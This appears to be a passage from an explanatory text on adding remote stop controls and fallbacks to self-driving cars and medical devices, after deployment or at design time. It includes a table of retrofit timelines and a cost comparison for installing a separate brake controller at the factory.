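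These examples show that a scoped stop can sometimes be added after deployment. In each case, the cars already had a data link, brakes that computers could control, and maps that distinguished freeways from streets. A single company could also update all the cars, so adding the stop took only new instructions for equipment that already worked.

| Late addition | Plausible time | What it relies on |
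|---|---|---|
| Ban on an area or type of road | Hours to days | A data link, and a map that marks the roads |
| Stop for one group of customers or patients | Weeks to months | People who can still supply the missing information |
| New remote stop command | Months, with testing | A controller that can brake without the driving software |
| More remote staff, or retrained clinicians | Months to years | Enough recruits, and time to practise |

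Even software changes can require a visit to the depot because, as Bhattacharjee and Shi note, technicians can't recalibrate a sensor or realign hardware over the air. An update may contain gigabytes of data, and a car in an underground garage may not receive it for some time. A ban sent as a short message can therefore protect people before the full update arrives.

### What to settle at the design stage

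Engineers must choose a car's backup steering, brakes and power for the fastest road it will ever use. A company that starts on city streets and plans to add freeways later should install the freeway hardware from the start, or accept that its first cars will stay in the city. The stop command also needs its own route to the brakes, through a processor that keeps running when the driving computer fails.

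A medical device needs a physical control that works when its screen doesn't, and a fallback that keeps the patient safe while the algorithm is off. It also needs a secure way to receive updates, because without one the manufacturer may have to replace every device. Manufacturers should record the serial number of each safety-critical part as they install it, and software should store its version with every result from the first day.

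If a company isn't sure that it will need a part, it can leave space, wiring and a connector for it. That costs much less than the part itself and makes a later installation quicker. The choice between fitting the part now and waiting comes down to a simple comparison:

fit it now if cost now < probability of needing it later × cost of the retrofit

Suppose a separate brake controller costs $400 in the factory and $6,000 as a retrofit, including the days the car spends off the road. Fitting it in the factory is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above about 7%. This comparison doesn't count injuries that happen before the retrofit is finished, so the company should fit the controller even if the chance is somewhat lower.
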